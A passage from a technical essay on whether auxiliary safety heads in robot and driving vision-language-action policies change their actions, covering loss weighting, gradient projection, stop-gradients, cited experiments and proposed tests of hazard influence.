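and training adjusts the numbers σ_a and σ_s along with the network's weights. A large σ reduces the weight of its loss, while the logarithms prevent both from growing without limit. If the two losses stayed constant, the best values would be σ_a² = L_act and σ_s² = 2L_safe. Substituting these gives an effective loss weight of

λ = L_act/L_safe.

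The method therefore gives more weight to whichever loss is smaller. If the action loss is 0.02 and the safety loss is 0.20, the effective λ is 0.1. If the safety loss then falls to 0.02, λ rises to 1. The safety gradient usually shrinks along with its loss, so the head's influence on the backbone may grow less than tenfold. The rule is still questionable for safety labels, because when accidents are rare, a head can reach a low loss just by giving every chunk a low accident probability.

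Uncertainty weighting adds only two parameters and needs no extra pass through the network. But it doesn't account for whether the gradients of the two losses conflict, or for how bad it would be to hit someone's hand. Its derivation also treats the action loss as the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian error, which suits a regression head better than a flow-matching one.

### Removing the conflicting part

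Gradient projection changes the direction of the update when the losses conflict. The best-known version is PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). With λ included in g_safe, the rule for two losses is to check whether g_act·g_safe is negative, and if it is, to compute

g′_safe = g_safe − (g_act·g_safe/|g_act|²) g_act

g′_act = g_act − (g_act·g_safe/|g_safe|²) g_safe

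and update the backbone with g′_act + g′_safe. Each formula removes the part of one gradient that points against the other. If the dot product isn't negative, the update is the ordinary sum.

With PCGrad, the action loss in the λ = 1 example falls at 91% of its normal rate instead of rising. However, the combined gradient is about 4.2 times as long as the action gradient and mostly perpendicular to it. A step that long may still harm the policy, because the first-order estimate becomes unreliable. PCGrad therefore doesn't remove the need to choose λ. Adam also rescales each weight's step after the projection, which can bring some of the conflict back.

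The method needs a separate backward pass through the backbone for each loss, and memory for both gradients. For a backbone of two billion weights, one extra gradient stored at two bytes per weight takes about 4 GB.

Zhu and colleagues tested PCGrad on their policy that predicts future observations. The average cosine between the two losses' gradients rose from −0.29 to −0.09, and the share of gradient pairs with a negative cosine fell from 39% to 21%. Projected gradients can't have a negative cosine, so these values were presumably measured before projection. If so, training with PCGrad led to weights at which the two losses conflicted less.

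PCGrad raised success on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, from 52.4% to 57.6%, and success on real robots from 48% to 55%. OpenVLA-OFT, the policy that Zhu and colleagues built on, has no prediction loss and scored 58.8% in simulation and 55% on a real robot. PCGrad therefore seems to have undone most of the harm from adding the prediction loss without making that loss useful.

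Their own design avoids the conflict by training in two stages. The first stage learns features from future observations and actions together. The second freezes the module that produces these features, feeds its output to the policy, and trains on the action loss alone. This design reached 72.3% in simulation and 70% on real robots. It also changes how the policy represents and uses the predictions, so the gain can't be attributed only to separating the losses.

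### Blocking the gradient

*FineART* (2026), which describes a dataset and policy for two-armed robots, defines the stop-gradient operator sg by two properties: sg(x) = x when the network computes its output, and the derivative of sg(x) is zero when training computes gradients. When the safety head receives sg(h) instead of h, the backbone's update becomes

θ_b ← θ_b − ηg_act.

The table compares this method with the others on the same example. The unit is the rate at which backbone updates lower the action loss when training uses that loss alone. A negative number means that the action loss rises.

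| Method | Fall in action loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | 1.00 | −1.20 |
| Fixed weight, λ = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Fixed weight, λ = 1 | −0.20 | 14.80 |
| PCGrad, λ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.46 |
| PCGrad, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 14.56 |

With a stop-gradient, the action loss falls at its full rate, but its updates to the backbone raise the safety loss by changing the features the safety head uses. The head has to keep adapting to these changes. If training gradually discards information about the hand because the demonstrated actions don't depend on it, the head cannot recover that information.

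The main trade-off with a stop-gradient is that it protects the policy from a badly weighted or badly labelled safety loss, but also prevents the safety labels from improving the features that the action head uses. It adds little computation, since the safety loss needs no backward pass through the backbone. The safety-loss weight λ also matters much less, because it affects only the safety head.

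Knowledge insulation uses the same operator for a different purpose, which is to block the action head's gradient from reaching the backbone. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* because developers usually attach a new action head with random weights to a pretrained backbone, and the early gradients from that head can damage what the backbone has learned about images and language. In one of their examples, a robot told to put a spoon in a bin ignored the instruction and picked up a piece of trash.

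Freezing the backbone would avoid the damage, but a backbone without robot training lacks features the action head needs, and Driess and colleagues report 0% success with this approach. They instead train the backbone to predict actions as discrete tokens, while a flow-matching head learns to output continuous movements from the same features. The two parts interact only through attention layers, where the action head reads vectors called keys and values from the backbone. Driess and colleagues apply the stop-gradient to these vectors. The flow-matching loss then adjusts a separate set of weights, so they can set its multiplier to 1.

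Kadam and Parsa list knowledge insulation as a general refinement for VLA policies, so developers may want to combine it with a safety head. In that case, the safety gradient could conflict with the gradient from the discrete action tokens rather than the one from the flow-matching loss. The flow-matching head would have to use whatever features resulted, because its loss could no longer correct them. A developer who lets the safety gradient into an insulated backbone should therefore measure its cosine with the token-loss gradient.

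### A test with an affordance head

*Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a stop-gradient on an extra head. The head predicts affordances (places in a scene where the robot can usefully act), not safety. For each camera image, it outputs a map of where the gripper will next make task-relevant contact.

The labels come from replaying demonstrations in a physics simulator, without human annotators. For each frame, a program finds the next object the gripper touches, locates the contact point in the image, and marks it with a blurred spot. While the arm reaches for a mug, the spot stays on the mug. Once the arm has grasped the mug, the spot moves to the plate where the mug should go.

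The policy has a two-billion-parameter backbone and a flow-matching action head. An and colleagues trained each main version for 20,000 steps with the same data and random seed. They tested these versions on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, and ran each task 50 times. The Object suite varies the objects, the Spatial suite varies their layout, and the Goal suite varies the instructions for similar scenes. The Long suite has tasks with several steps.

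In four versions, a stop-gradient keeps the safety head's gradients from reaching the backbone, and a learned layer called a bridge feeds some of the safety head's internal features to the action head. These versions differ in how the bridge combines the features and in whether its weights start at zero or at random values.

| Version | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
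| No extra head | 98.0% | 98.6% | 90.6% | 85.2% | 93.1% |
| Gradient allowed into backbone | 100.0% | 92.0% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| Gradient blocked, concatenated, zero start | 99.4% | 98.2% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 93.8% |
| Gradient blocked, added, zero start | 98.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| Gradient blocked, concatenated, random start | 98.0% | 99.6% | 96.0% | 89.4% | 95.8% |
| Gradient blocked, added, random start | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

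When the gradient from the affordance loss was allowed into the backbone, the policy's success rate was 85.5%, compared with 93.1% for a policy with no extra head. Nearly all of the drop came from the Goal suite. An and colleagues conclude that the affordance loss damaged the backbone's ability to follow instructions. Success on the Object suite, where language matters less, reached 100%, which is consistent with their conclusion.

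The best version with the gradient blocked reached 96.2%, but the stop-gradient alone may not account for its full 10.7-point lead over the 85.5% result, because that version also uses the head's features at run time. The versions whose bridge started at zero barely use those features, and they lead by about 8 points. The 85.5% result also comes from a preliminary configuration, and in other preliminary runs success on the Goal suite fell below 32%. Letting the gradient through does appear to reduce success, but the size of the drop depends on details of the training.

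Letting an extra loss reach the backbone can help the policy. Xu and colleagues' two extra heads, each with a loss weight of 0.01, improved their policy through the shared weights. An and colleagues state that success was insensitive to λ, but they give no figures, and they are describing the version with a stop-gradient, where λ should matter little anyway. Training with the gradient allowed, at several small values of λ, would show whether the harm comes from the affordance loss itself or from giving it too much weight.

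Applying this result to safety heads requires further assumptions. The location of the next contact nearly specifies where the arm should move, whereas a collision label only marks a motion as bad, so the gradients could conflict more or less than they did here. In addition, LIBERO measures task success rather than contact.

### Feeding the head's features back

A head behind a stop-gradient can still influence the policy if the action head receives its output. An and colleagues do not feed back the finished map, which shows only where contact will happen. They use a feature r from an earlier stage of the head and combine it with the visual features v in one of two ways:

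v′ = v + Wr (addition)

v′ = W[v, r] (concatenation)

Addition leaves the original features intact, while concatenation passes both inputs through a new layer that can distort them. When the bridge started with random weights, addition did slightly better than concatenation (96.2% vs. 95.8%).

The starting weights made a bigger difference. Engineers often start new connections at zero so that the network initially behaves exactly as it did before. Here, random starting weights scored 2.0 points higher than zero weights with concatenation and 2.6 higher with addition. An and colleagues argue that a bridge starting at zero hardly grows because the action head can already extract the same information from v. The bridge's weights reached only a few percent of the size of those in the direct path. A random start forces the action head to adapt to the new features from the first step, but the action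 loss begins about ten times higher and takes a few hundred steps to recover.

To check whether the policy used the bridge, they replaced r with zeros at run time. For the concatenated version that started at zero, success on the Goal suite went from 94.8% to 95.6%, a change within noise. In preliminary runs with a random start, the same replacement cut Goal success by 28 points. Developers can apply this test to a safety head with almost no extra work. If zeroing the head's features leaves the actions unchanged, the policy isn't using them.

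An and colleagues say the zero-start versions still help during training, because they beat the policy without a head on the Goal suite. The evidence is weak because the two versions average only 0.5 and 0.7 points higher than that policy, the study used one training seed, and one of the versions did worse on the Long suite.

Starting the weights at zero can be a reasonable choice. Zhang and colleagues did so for FALCON, although they did not report a comparison with random weights. FALCON's added features come from a separate model trained to reconstruct 3D scenes, so they may contain information that the backbone lacks. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding the features just before the action head worked better on CALVIN than inserting them into the vision-language model, with an average of 3.91 completed tasks compared with 3.79.

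Giving a policy the true contact map as an input can make it perform worse. An and colleagues trained a policy that received the map as a third input image. It averaged 88.3% success, compared with 94.0% for a matching policy without the map, and lost 19 points on the Long suite. They suspect that the policy learned to rely on the map as a shortcut and used the instruction less.

A comparable test in driving used an actual risk score. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, trained a collision detector called VLAAD separately from the driving policy. They then froze it and gave its score to the policy as an extra input, next to the car's speed and navigation command. The collision loss therefore did not update the policy's weights, and only the action loss determined how the policy used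 the score.

The detector's training labels covered whole video clips. Instead of copying each label to every frame, Koran and colleagues split a clip into T short pieces, computed a score z_t for each, and combined them as

z = (1/γ) ln[(1/T) Σ_t exp(γz_t)].

The combined score is close to the average of the pieces' scores when γ is small and close to the highest of them when γ is large, so with a large γ one dangerous moment is enough to mark the whole clip as dangerous. The cross-entropy loss applies only to the combined score, so the detector can still give a low risk to the uneventful parts of an accident video.

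Adding a risk score to fine-tuning reduced collisions only when the detector was trained on short pieces rather than whole clips. On simulated routes in a town that the policy had not been trained on, the original policy had 1.65 collisions per kilometre. Fine-tuning it without a risk score gave 1.73, and adding a score from the detector trained on whole clips gave 1.87. With the detector trained on short pieces, the rate was 1.61, only 2% lower than the original policy's. A combined driving score rose by 14%, from 4.44 to 5.07 out of 100.

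In both the bridge and the driving policy, the action loss rewards using the added signal only where it helps predict what the demonstrator did. If the recordings never showed a hand near the pan, they would give the policy no example of how to respond to a high score.

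## Why an accurate safety head can leave the actions unchanged

Developers who let the safety gradient into the backbone usually hope that the robot will move more safely as a result. For the kitchen robot, that hope rests on four premises:

1. The safety loss changes the features that the action head and the safety head share.
2. The changed features represent the hand near the pan in a more usable form.
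3. The action head uses that part of the features.
4. In the demonstrations, people moved the pan differently when a hand was near.

If any of these is false, the head can predict contact accurately while the arm swings the pan much as it did before.

### An objection to each premise

The safety loss can fall without changing the backbone much. A backbone pretrained on web images probably already separates kitchens with hands from kitchens without them, so the head may only need to find suitable weights w. Once its predictions are nearly right, p − y is close to zero, and so is the gradient that reaches the features. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) avoids a related problem by freezing its collision model while the policy learns to plan motions that the model scores as low-risk. Otherwise, training could lower the risk loss by changing the collision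 model instead of the motions.

Even if the features change, they may not become more useful for steering. A collision label is 1 for yes or 0 for no. A hand 5 cm to the left of the pan's path and a hand 5 cm to the right might both get a 1, so the safety loss doesn't train the backbone to tell these cases apart, which the arm needs to do to go around the hand.

The action head may also be insensitive to what the safety loss adds to the features. Suppose it computes a velocity a = Vh from the features h, where V is a matrix of weights. If w is the safety head's weight vector, adding δw to the features raises that head's raw score, before the logistic function, by δ|w|² and changes the velocity by δVw. If Vw = 0, the predicted risk can go from 0.1 to 0.9 while the velocity stays the same. Real action heads are more complicated, but a policy can receive features and hardly use them. In An and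 colleagues' experiment, replacing the extra head's features with zeros barely affected success.

The premise about demonstrations is the most likely to be false, because many teams record demonstrations with nobody near the robot. Safety labels then have to come from other data, such as the failure recordings that *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) requires for its risk heads. But a recording of a pan hitting a hand doesn't show what the arm should have done, and the policy shouldn't imitate it. The head can learn about the hazard from such recordings, but the action loss still has no example of a safe response.

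### With unlimited data, the loss weight drops out

A short derivation shows how much depends on the demonstrations. Write x for everything the policy observes, A for the demonstrated action chunk and y for the safety label. Training minimises

J(π, f) = E[ℓ_act(π(x), A)] + λE[ℓ_safe(f(x), y)],

where π is the policy, f is the safety head together with the backbone, ℓ_act and ℓ_safe are the losses on a single example, and E is the average over the training distribution.

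The policy and the safety head share a backbone, but with unlimited capacity this doesn't constrain them. The backbone can pass on everything that either head needs, so π and f can be any two functions of x. Let m_act be the lowest action loss that any function can reach, and m_safe the lowest safety loss. Then

J(π, f) ≥ m_act + λm_safe.

A network can reach this bound if, for instance, its backbone computes the best action prediction and the best safety prediction side by side and passes each to its own head. The minimum of the joint loss is therefore m_act + λm_safe, and for every λ above zero, a network reaches it only if its action loss is m_act. A policy trained on the action loss alone would also end at m_act.

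What the best predictions are depends only on their own targets. With squared error for the actions and cross-entropy for safety, they are

π*(x) = E[A | x] and f*(x) = P(y = 1 | x).

The best policy outputs the average of what demonstrators did in a given situation, and the best safety head outputs the probability of a violation. Neither output depends on λ. A flow-matching action head would reproduce the full distribution of demonstrated action chunks instead of their average, but that distribution doesn't depend on λ either. The result is the same if the safety head also receives the recorded action.

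Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, prove a version of this for linear regression. They consider k tasks that share one layer, each with its own output weights. If the shared layer has at least k dimensions, some joint optimum gives every task the same solution it would have if trained alone. They conclude that no information transfers between the tasks in this case, and extend the result to a simple nonlinear network. For two tasks, the shared layer needs only two dimensions to meet this condition, and a VLA backbone has thousands.

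The derivation holds only if the safety loss scores just the head's prediction. If the loss scores the policy's own output, the best action has to balance two terms. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), an early driving policy trained by imitation, has such a loss. Its recordings contained no real collisions, so it adds a penalty for any overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects. This penalty changes the training target, unlike a safety head that only takes features as input.

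### Demonstrators who stop and demonstrators who don't

Suppose the demonstrators always move the pan at 0.5 m/s, whether or not a hand is near. The policy with the lowest training loss then also moves the pan towards a hand at 0.5 m/s, even if the safety head has an AUROC of 1 and the features represent every finger. If the action head slowed to 0.2 m/s near hands, it would add (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 to the squared error in each frame where a hand is near, without reducing the safety loss.

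Demonstrators may also be inconsistent. If one in ten stops for a person's hand and the rest continue at 0.5 m/s, an action head trained by regression learns to move at 0.45 m/s, which does not protect the person. A flow-matching action head learns to stop about one time in ten. A more accurate safety head would not change either behavior.

If every demonstrator stops when a hand comes near, a policy trained on unlimited data learns to stop even without a safety head, because stopping lowers the action loss. With limited data, the head might help. Suppose only 20 recordings include a hand, and in 15 of them the person also wears an apron. The policy can then lower the action loss a lot by learning to stop for aprons. Training the safety head on several thousand extra labelled images, showing hands with and without aprons, would favour features that represent the hand itself. The action head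 could then learn from the 20 recordings to stop when those features are active.

Experiments that change the demonstrated actions show how much those actions matter. *MobileH2R* (2025) uses synthetic demonstrations to train a mobile robot to take objects from people. Removing avoidance of future obstacles from the demonstrations raised the share of trials with human contact from 10.9% to 16.1%. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) starts from a simulated policy that pursues prohibited targets and trains it to imitate a fallback action instead. When the action loss did not include the fallback, the policy still reached the prohibited target in 99.7% of cases on one set of tasks and 100% on another. When the loss included only the fallback, the policy rarely reached the target but also failed every permitted task. *HazardArena* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on safe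 tasks alone also raised success on matching hazardous ones.

### Where λ matters again

Real training uses finite data, finite networks and a finite number of steps, so the safety loss can affect the actions, but the direction of the effect is harder to predict.

Wu and colleagues give a condition under which one task helps another when data are finite. Both tasks are linear regressions that must share a single feature. Let φ be the angle between the weight vectors that solve the two tasks separately, and let κ measure how unevenly the helped task's data are spread across directions (κ = 1 means evenly). If c = κ sin φ is at most 1/3 and the helping task has enough data, the relative error in the helped task's weights is at most 6c plus a noise term.

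If demonstrators stop exactly when the safety label is 1, the weights that predict the label and the weights that predict the speed point along the same line, and the bound is small. If demonstrators never react to hands, the two weight vectors may be perpendicular, and the theorem doesn't apply. The bound loosens quickly as the angle between the vectors grows. At 5 degrees, with κ = 1 and no noise, it allows an error of about 52%, although the actual error could be much lower. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a helping task could make the other task worse when the two datasets varied in different directions.

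With limited capacity, λ can decide everything. Imagine a backbone that can pass on only one number, a weighted combination of the pan's position u and the hand's position z, which vary independently with variance 1. The action target is u and the safety target is z, and both losses are squared errors. If the combination is u·cos α + z·sin α, the best achievable total is

sin²α + λcos²α.

When λ is below 1, the minimum is at α = 0, so the number describes only the pan. When λ is above 1, the number describes only the hand, and the action head no longer receives the pan's position. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) proves more generally that the total predictive information shared features can provide across tasks is at most the features' capacity plus the redundancy between the labels. Closely related labels can reuse the same information, but weakly related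 labels need different information, which has to fit within the same limited capacity.

It isn't clear how close VLA backbones are to this limit. They have billions of weights, but developers often fine-tune only a small fraction of them, and only briefly. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) found that larger networks had less interference and more useful transfer, with diminishing returns as size increased. Its experiments combined data from different domains, so they don't directly contradict the result that a large shared layer permits no transfer, but they do suggest that the linear theory doesn't fully describe trained networks.

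The policy's actions are hardest to predict in scenes outside the demonstrations, because the action loss does not constrain them there. Policies with the same training loss can therefore act differently in such scenes. Suppose the demonstrations contain only bare hands, while the safety data also include hands in black oven gloves. Training the head on both kinds of hand may give them similar features. If the demonstrators stopped for bare hands, the arm will probably stop for gloved ones too. If the demonstrators were handing spoons to people, the arm may reach towards a gloved hand, even while carrying a hot pan.

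### Traffic-light heads on a driving policy

Driving is a useful test because the demonstrators clearly react to the hazard by braking for red lights. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) added two heads to a driving policy with a small language model of about 0.6 billion parameters. One predicts whether a relevant traffic light is present and whether it is red or green. The other predicts whether there is a stop line and, if so, its distance and orientation. The car's existing perception software supplies the labels.

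The heads read three extra tokens that pass through the language model along with the image. The action decoder can use these tokens because they come before the positions it reads from. However, Sudhakar and colleagues caution that accurate heads don't show that the decoder uses their information.

They also tested giving more weight to rare manoeuvres in the action loss. Hard braking appears in about 1.5% of frames and pulling away from rest in about 2.8%. Examples of braking or accelerating get a weight of up to 15, and the code then rescales the weights to average 1, so the overall size of the loss stays the same. Because this weighting changes the action loss directly, its effect has to be separated from that of the heads.

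Four versions of the policy allow most of that separation. In the table, position error is the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths over three seconds. An overshoot is a predicted path that crosses the stop line at a red light when the human driver stayed behind it. A false stop is a predicted near-stop at a green light when the driver drove on.

| Version | Position error near lights | Position error elsewhere | Red-light overshoots | Green-light false stops | Speed error at stop line |
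|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.274 m | 0.268 m | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s |
| Reweighting only | 0.264 m | 0.259 m | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Heads only | 0.255 m | 0.252 m | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s |
| Both | 0.247 m | 0.241 m | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s |

The heads alone lowered red-light overshoots from 7.3% to 6.8%, and adding reweighting lowered them no further. The heads and reweighting together reduced the speed error at the stop line by 12.7%, of which the heads alone account for 5.3 percentage points. Nobody measured overshoots with reweighting alone, so it might have produced the same drop as the heads.

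These results are evidence that auxiliary heads can change a policy's actions, but weaker evidence that the policy learned to use the colour of the light. Overshoots fell while false stops at green lights rose, as we would expect if the policy simply braked more readily at every junction. The heads also reduced position error by about 7% near lights and 6% elsewhere. A gain from knowing about lights and stop lines should have been concentrated near them, so a more general improvement in the features would fit these numbers better.

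Head accuracy and driving accuracy also didn't improve together. When Sudhakar and colleagues added reweighting to the heads, the stop-line head's average distance error rose from 2.45 to 2.63 metres, while the policy's paths got closer to the human driver's.

The differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. All the tests compare predictions with recorded drives, so the policy never controlled a car. One result suggests that the changes help the policy learn from fewer examples. The policy with both changes, trained on 75% of the recorded sequences, had fewer overshoots and lower position errors than the unmodified policy trained on all of them. That comparison wasn't run for the heads alone.

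### Heads that developers remove after training

Xu and colleagues trained two heads on a manipulation policy and left them unused at run time. This provides a cleaner test, since any effect on the actions must come through the learned weights. One head, the stage classifier, distinguishes handling from free motion, a binary output like that of many safety heads. The handling stage covers all frames in which a gripper is closed, plus 25 frames on either side.

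On four simulated tasks, the policy without extra heads succeeded 47.8% of the time. Adding only the stage classifier raised this to 54.3%, adding only the head that predicts the next gripper position raised it to 53.3%, and adding both raised it to 58.5%. The paper's text swaps the two single-head figures, but its per-task results support the order given here. With 400 episodes per version, the standard error of a difference is about 3.3 points, so the classifier's gain of 6.5 points is probably real. A classification label can apparently improve actions even if it doesn't specify a motion.

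This is close to the case in which demonstrators stop for the hand. The demonstrators' actions differ between the two stages, and the policy had only 50 demonstrations per task to learn the difference from. When Xu and colleagues replaced the next gripper position with the arm's position at the end of the current action chunk, success fell to 50.0%. The action loss already covers that position, so predicting it again adds little.

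The full version also raised average success across four tasks on a real arm from 40.0% to 62.5%, or from 16 to 25 successes in 40 trials. None of these tests measured contact with people or obstacles.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested another kind of removable head in a design called JAM. The head uses the current camera image to predict how a frozen network will encode an image recorded a moment later in the demonstration. The table compares this with training on actions alone and with predicting an encoding of the current image. It covers two backbones, Wan, which was pretrained to generate video, and Ovis-U1, which was pretrained to generate and edit images. LIBERO-Plus tests the policies on less familiar scenes by altering the standard LIBERO tasks, for example by moving the camera or changing the lighting.

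| Backbone | Extra prediction in training | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | none | 95.3% | 45.6% |
| Wan | current image | 95.8% | 44.6% |
| Wan | later images | 97.5% | 55.6% |
| Ovis-U1 | none | 90.2% | 61.4% |
| Ovis-U1 | current image | 94.6% | 69.7% |
| Ovis-U1 | later image | 96.8% | 80.0% |

Predicting the current image barely helped Wan, while predicting later images raised its success on LIBERO-Plus by 10 points. This may be because later images depend on what the demonstrator did, so they contain information about the action. A label that records only whether a hazard is present, like the current image, does not show what the demonstrator did next. However, predicting the current image raised Ovis-U1's success on LIBERO-Plus by 8 points, which complicates this explanation.

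For both backbones, the gain from later images was larger on the altered tasks than on the standard ones. This fits the theory, since the demonstrations constrain the policy's behaviour least in unfamiliar scenes. But the extra head sometimes lowered success. With Qwen3.5-2B, a vision-language backbone, it raised success under changed backgrounds from 54.8% to 81.7%, but lowered success from 68.0% to 61.4% when the robot started in a different state. With DINOv2-L, an image encoder trained without language, it lowered success under changed backgrounds from 85.5% to 77.4%. Each type of change covers only about 200 tasks, so the two drops may be partly noise.

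λ also made a difference in practice. Without the extra head, the policy with the Wan backbone averaged 95.3% on LIBERO. With it, the average was 95.7% at λ = 0.4, 97.5% at 0.6 and 96.8% at 0.7. These are single training runs, but when Yu and colleagues trained a similar version three times, its averages stayed within 0.25 points of each other.

### Risk accuracy beside collision rate

*SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports both how well driving models recognise risk and how often their planned paths collide. Its policy generates a written risk assessment, and an action head then outputs a four-second path. The table shows results on DeepAccident, a set of simulated traffic scenes with many collisions.

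| Model | Risk accuracy | Risk recall | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.2% | 58.1% | 7.29% |
| Llama-3.2-V | 75.6% | 63.7% | 5.91% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 76.9% | 63.5% | 5.85% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 79.8% | 69.2% | 6.10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.3% | 64.7% | 5.13% |
| SafeAlign-VLA | 85.8% | 81.9% | 3.36% |

Among the six models, those that recognise risk more accurately mostly collide less, but DeepSeek-VL has both the second-highest recall and the second-highest collision rate. The overall pattern doesn't show that recognising risk prevents collisions, because a stronger model would probably do better at both tasks anyway.

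Tian and colleagues also changed the actions SafeAlign-VLA learns from, which is another likely cause of its lower collision rate. Wherever a recorded path came within two seconds of a collision, they generated alternative paths with different speeds and used the one with the best planning score as the training target. They then used reinforcement learning to reward safer paths. No version of the policy combines the risk text with the original paths, so the effect of the risk labels alone is unknown.

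The reinforcement learning stage shows that actions can change while risk recognition stays the same. In this stage, Tian and colleagues freeze the image encoder and the language model and train only the action head and the layer that feeds it. The frozen parts produce the risk text, so the risk assessment of a given scene should stay the same. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving data, the policy scored 98.4 for keeping a safe time to collision before this stage, 96.1 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 98.1 after the full method, which uses safe and unsafe paths as reference points.

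### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a robot manipulation policy with and without a safety head on the same data and then counted safety violations. *CoFreeVLA* comes closest, with 30 trials on each of five two-armed tasks for every version of its system. However, these versions add a gate, a recovery movement and policy refinement, and the extra heads for clearance and time to collision guide the recovery at run time, so none of them isolates the effect of training the policy and safety head together. *SafeLoop* (2026) adds its hazard predictor to frozen policies, so it can't test this effect either.

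Other studies have part of the design needed to test whether a safety label changes a policy's actions. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) trains the same policy on the same data with the weight of a video-prediction loss set to 1 or 0. The robot packed soft parts successfully in 20 of 20 attempts with the extra loss and in 13 of 20 without it, but the comparison covers only successes. *Fly as Instructed* (2026) measures a drone's collisions. Removing the auxiliary signals from its safety training raised the collision rate from 17.1% to 35.3% over 170 episodes. That ablation removes geometric feedback and feedback about sides together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single safety label.

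A higher success rate doesn't show that a policy has become safer. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examined six published navigation systems and found contact in 38.5% to 56.8% of their successful episodes. An extra head could therefore raise the success rate while leaving the violation rate unchanged or even increasing it.

The missing experiment would not be especially hard to run. Developers could train three versions of one policy: one without a safety head, one with a head whose gradient reaches the backbone, and one with the same head trained on shuffled safety labels. Comparing the last two would show whether any benefit comes from the labels' content or just from the extra loss. Violations are common enough to count, since the unmodified policies tested in *VLSA* (2025) avoided collisions in fewer than 20% of episodes with obstacles. At that rate, 300 episodes per version would give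 a standard error of about 3.5 points for the difference between two versions, small enough to detect a 10-point drop in violations.

Each version should be trained twice, once on demonstrations in which people avoid the obstacle and once on demonstrations in which they ignore it. If the derivation applies to real networks, the head should make little difference in familiar scenes when the demonstrators ignored the obstacle. The head should help most when the demonstrators avoided the obstacle but only a few recordings show this.

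## Do robot policies act on the hazards they register?

The training comparison proposed above would show whether adding a safety head changes a policy's actions. Researchers can already test whether the hazard information in an existing policy's features affects its actions.

### Presence, readability and influence

Three claims about the kitchen robot are easy to confuse: its features contain information about the hand near the pan, a classifier can extract this information, and the information affects how the arm moves.

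A probe can fail to detect information that is present in the features. Suppose one feature is +1 when the pan is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, a second feature encodes the hand's position in the same way, and the hand is in danger only when both are on the same side. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, because no weighted sum of the two features ranks the dangerous cases above the safe ones. A probe with a hidden layer could reach 1.

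The readout's design also matters in practice. Cercola and colleagues trained a distance readout for their frozen driving policy. At new locations, its average error was 3.28 metres when it used summary statistics over the whole image and 2.21 metres when a small attention layer could pick out individual parts of the same image.

A successful probe or an accurate safety head supports the claims about presence and readability, as long as the test rules out giveaways such as the aprons mentioned earlier. It provides little evidence of influence because the action head may not use the features that the probe reads.

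To test influence, researchers need an intervention that changes only the hazard. Write o₁ for the camera images with the hand, o₀ for the same images without it, and e for all other inputs, such as the instruction and the robot's recent motion. The effect of the hand is

Δ = D(π(A | o₁, e), π(A | o₀, e)),

where D measures how far apart the two distributions of action chunks are. If Δ is zero, the hand has no influence on the action in this scene, however well a probe detects it. A large Δ doesn't guarantee safety, since the arm might move towards the hand, so researchers also need to check the direction and size of the change.

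### Matched scenes with and without an obstacle

Cercola and colleagues studied Alpamayo-1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it generates a 6.4-second trajectory. They distinguish three possible causes of an unsafe plan: the features may not represent the hazard, the action head may be unable to produce a safe response, or the features and the action head may both be adequate but the hazard has too little influence on the plan.

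One test used pairs of scenes built in CARLA, a driving simulator. The two scenes in a pair have the same location, camera setup and recent car motion, but only one has a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. Across 144 scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the sampled trajectories entered the obstacle's footprint, the area of road it occupied. At six other sites, the figure was 65.0%.

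The policy's features represented the obstacle, since a linear probe on them separated scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The policy's plans still entered the obstacle's footprint in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away.

To test the action head, Cercola and colleagues gave the sampler the obstacle's exact position through the penalty E introduced earlier. The share of trajectories entering the footprint fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining cases had the obstacle at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop. A strong enough penalty could bend almost any trajectory, whatever the action head had learned, so the unguided policy provides better evidence. At 8 metres, most of its trajectories braked nearly to a stop, though too late, which shows that the action head can produce hard braking.

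That leaves weak influence as the most likely cause, but the 58.1% figure doesn't measure influence by itself. We would also need to know how often the plans for the empty road cross the same spot. A rate of 95% would mean the obstacle changed many plans, while 60% would mean it changed almost none.

### The role of speed history

A more direct test changes one input at a time. On 120 real driving clips, Cercola and colleagues blanked the cameras, removed the car's recent motion, or swapped the written reasoning, and measured how far the planned trajectory shifted along the road. Removing the recent motion shifted it roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the reasoning had the smallest effect. The pattern was similar on 120 clips of unusual events such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic. The cameras mattered much more for steering.

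Some dependence on speed history is expected, because any planner needs the car's current speed to work out where the car will be in six seconds, and on an open road the images give little reason to change that speed. A policy that braked perfectly for obstacles could still depend heavily on speed history in most clips.

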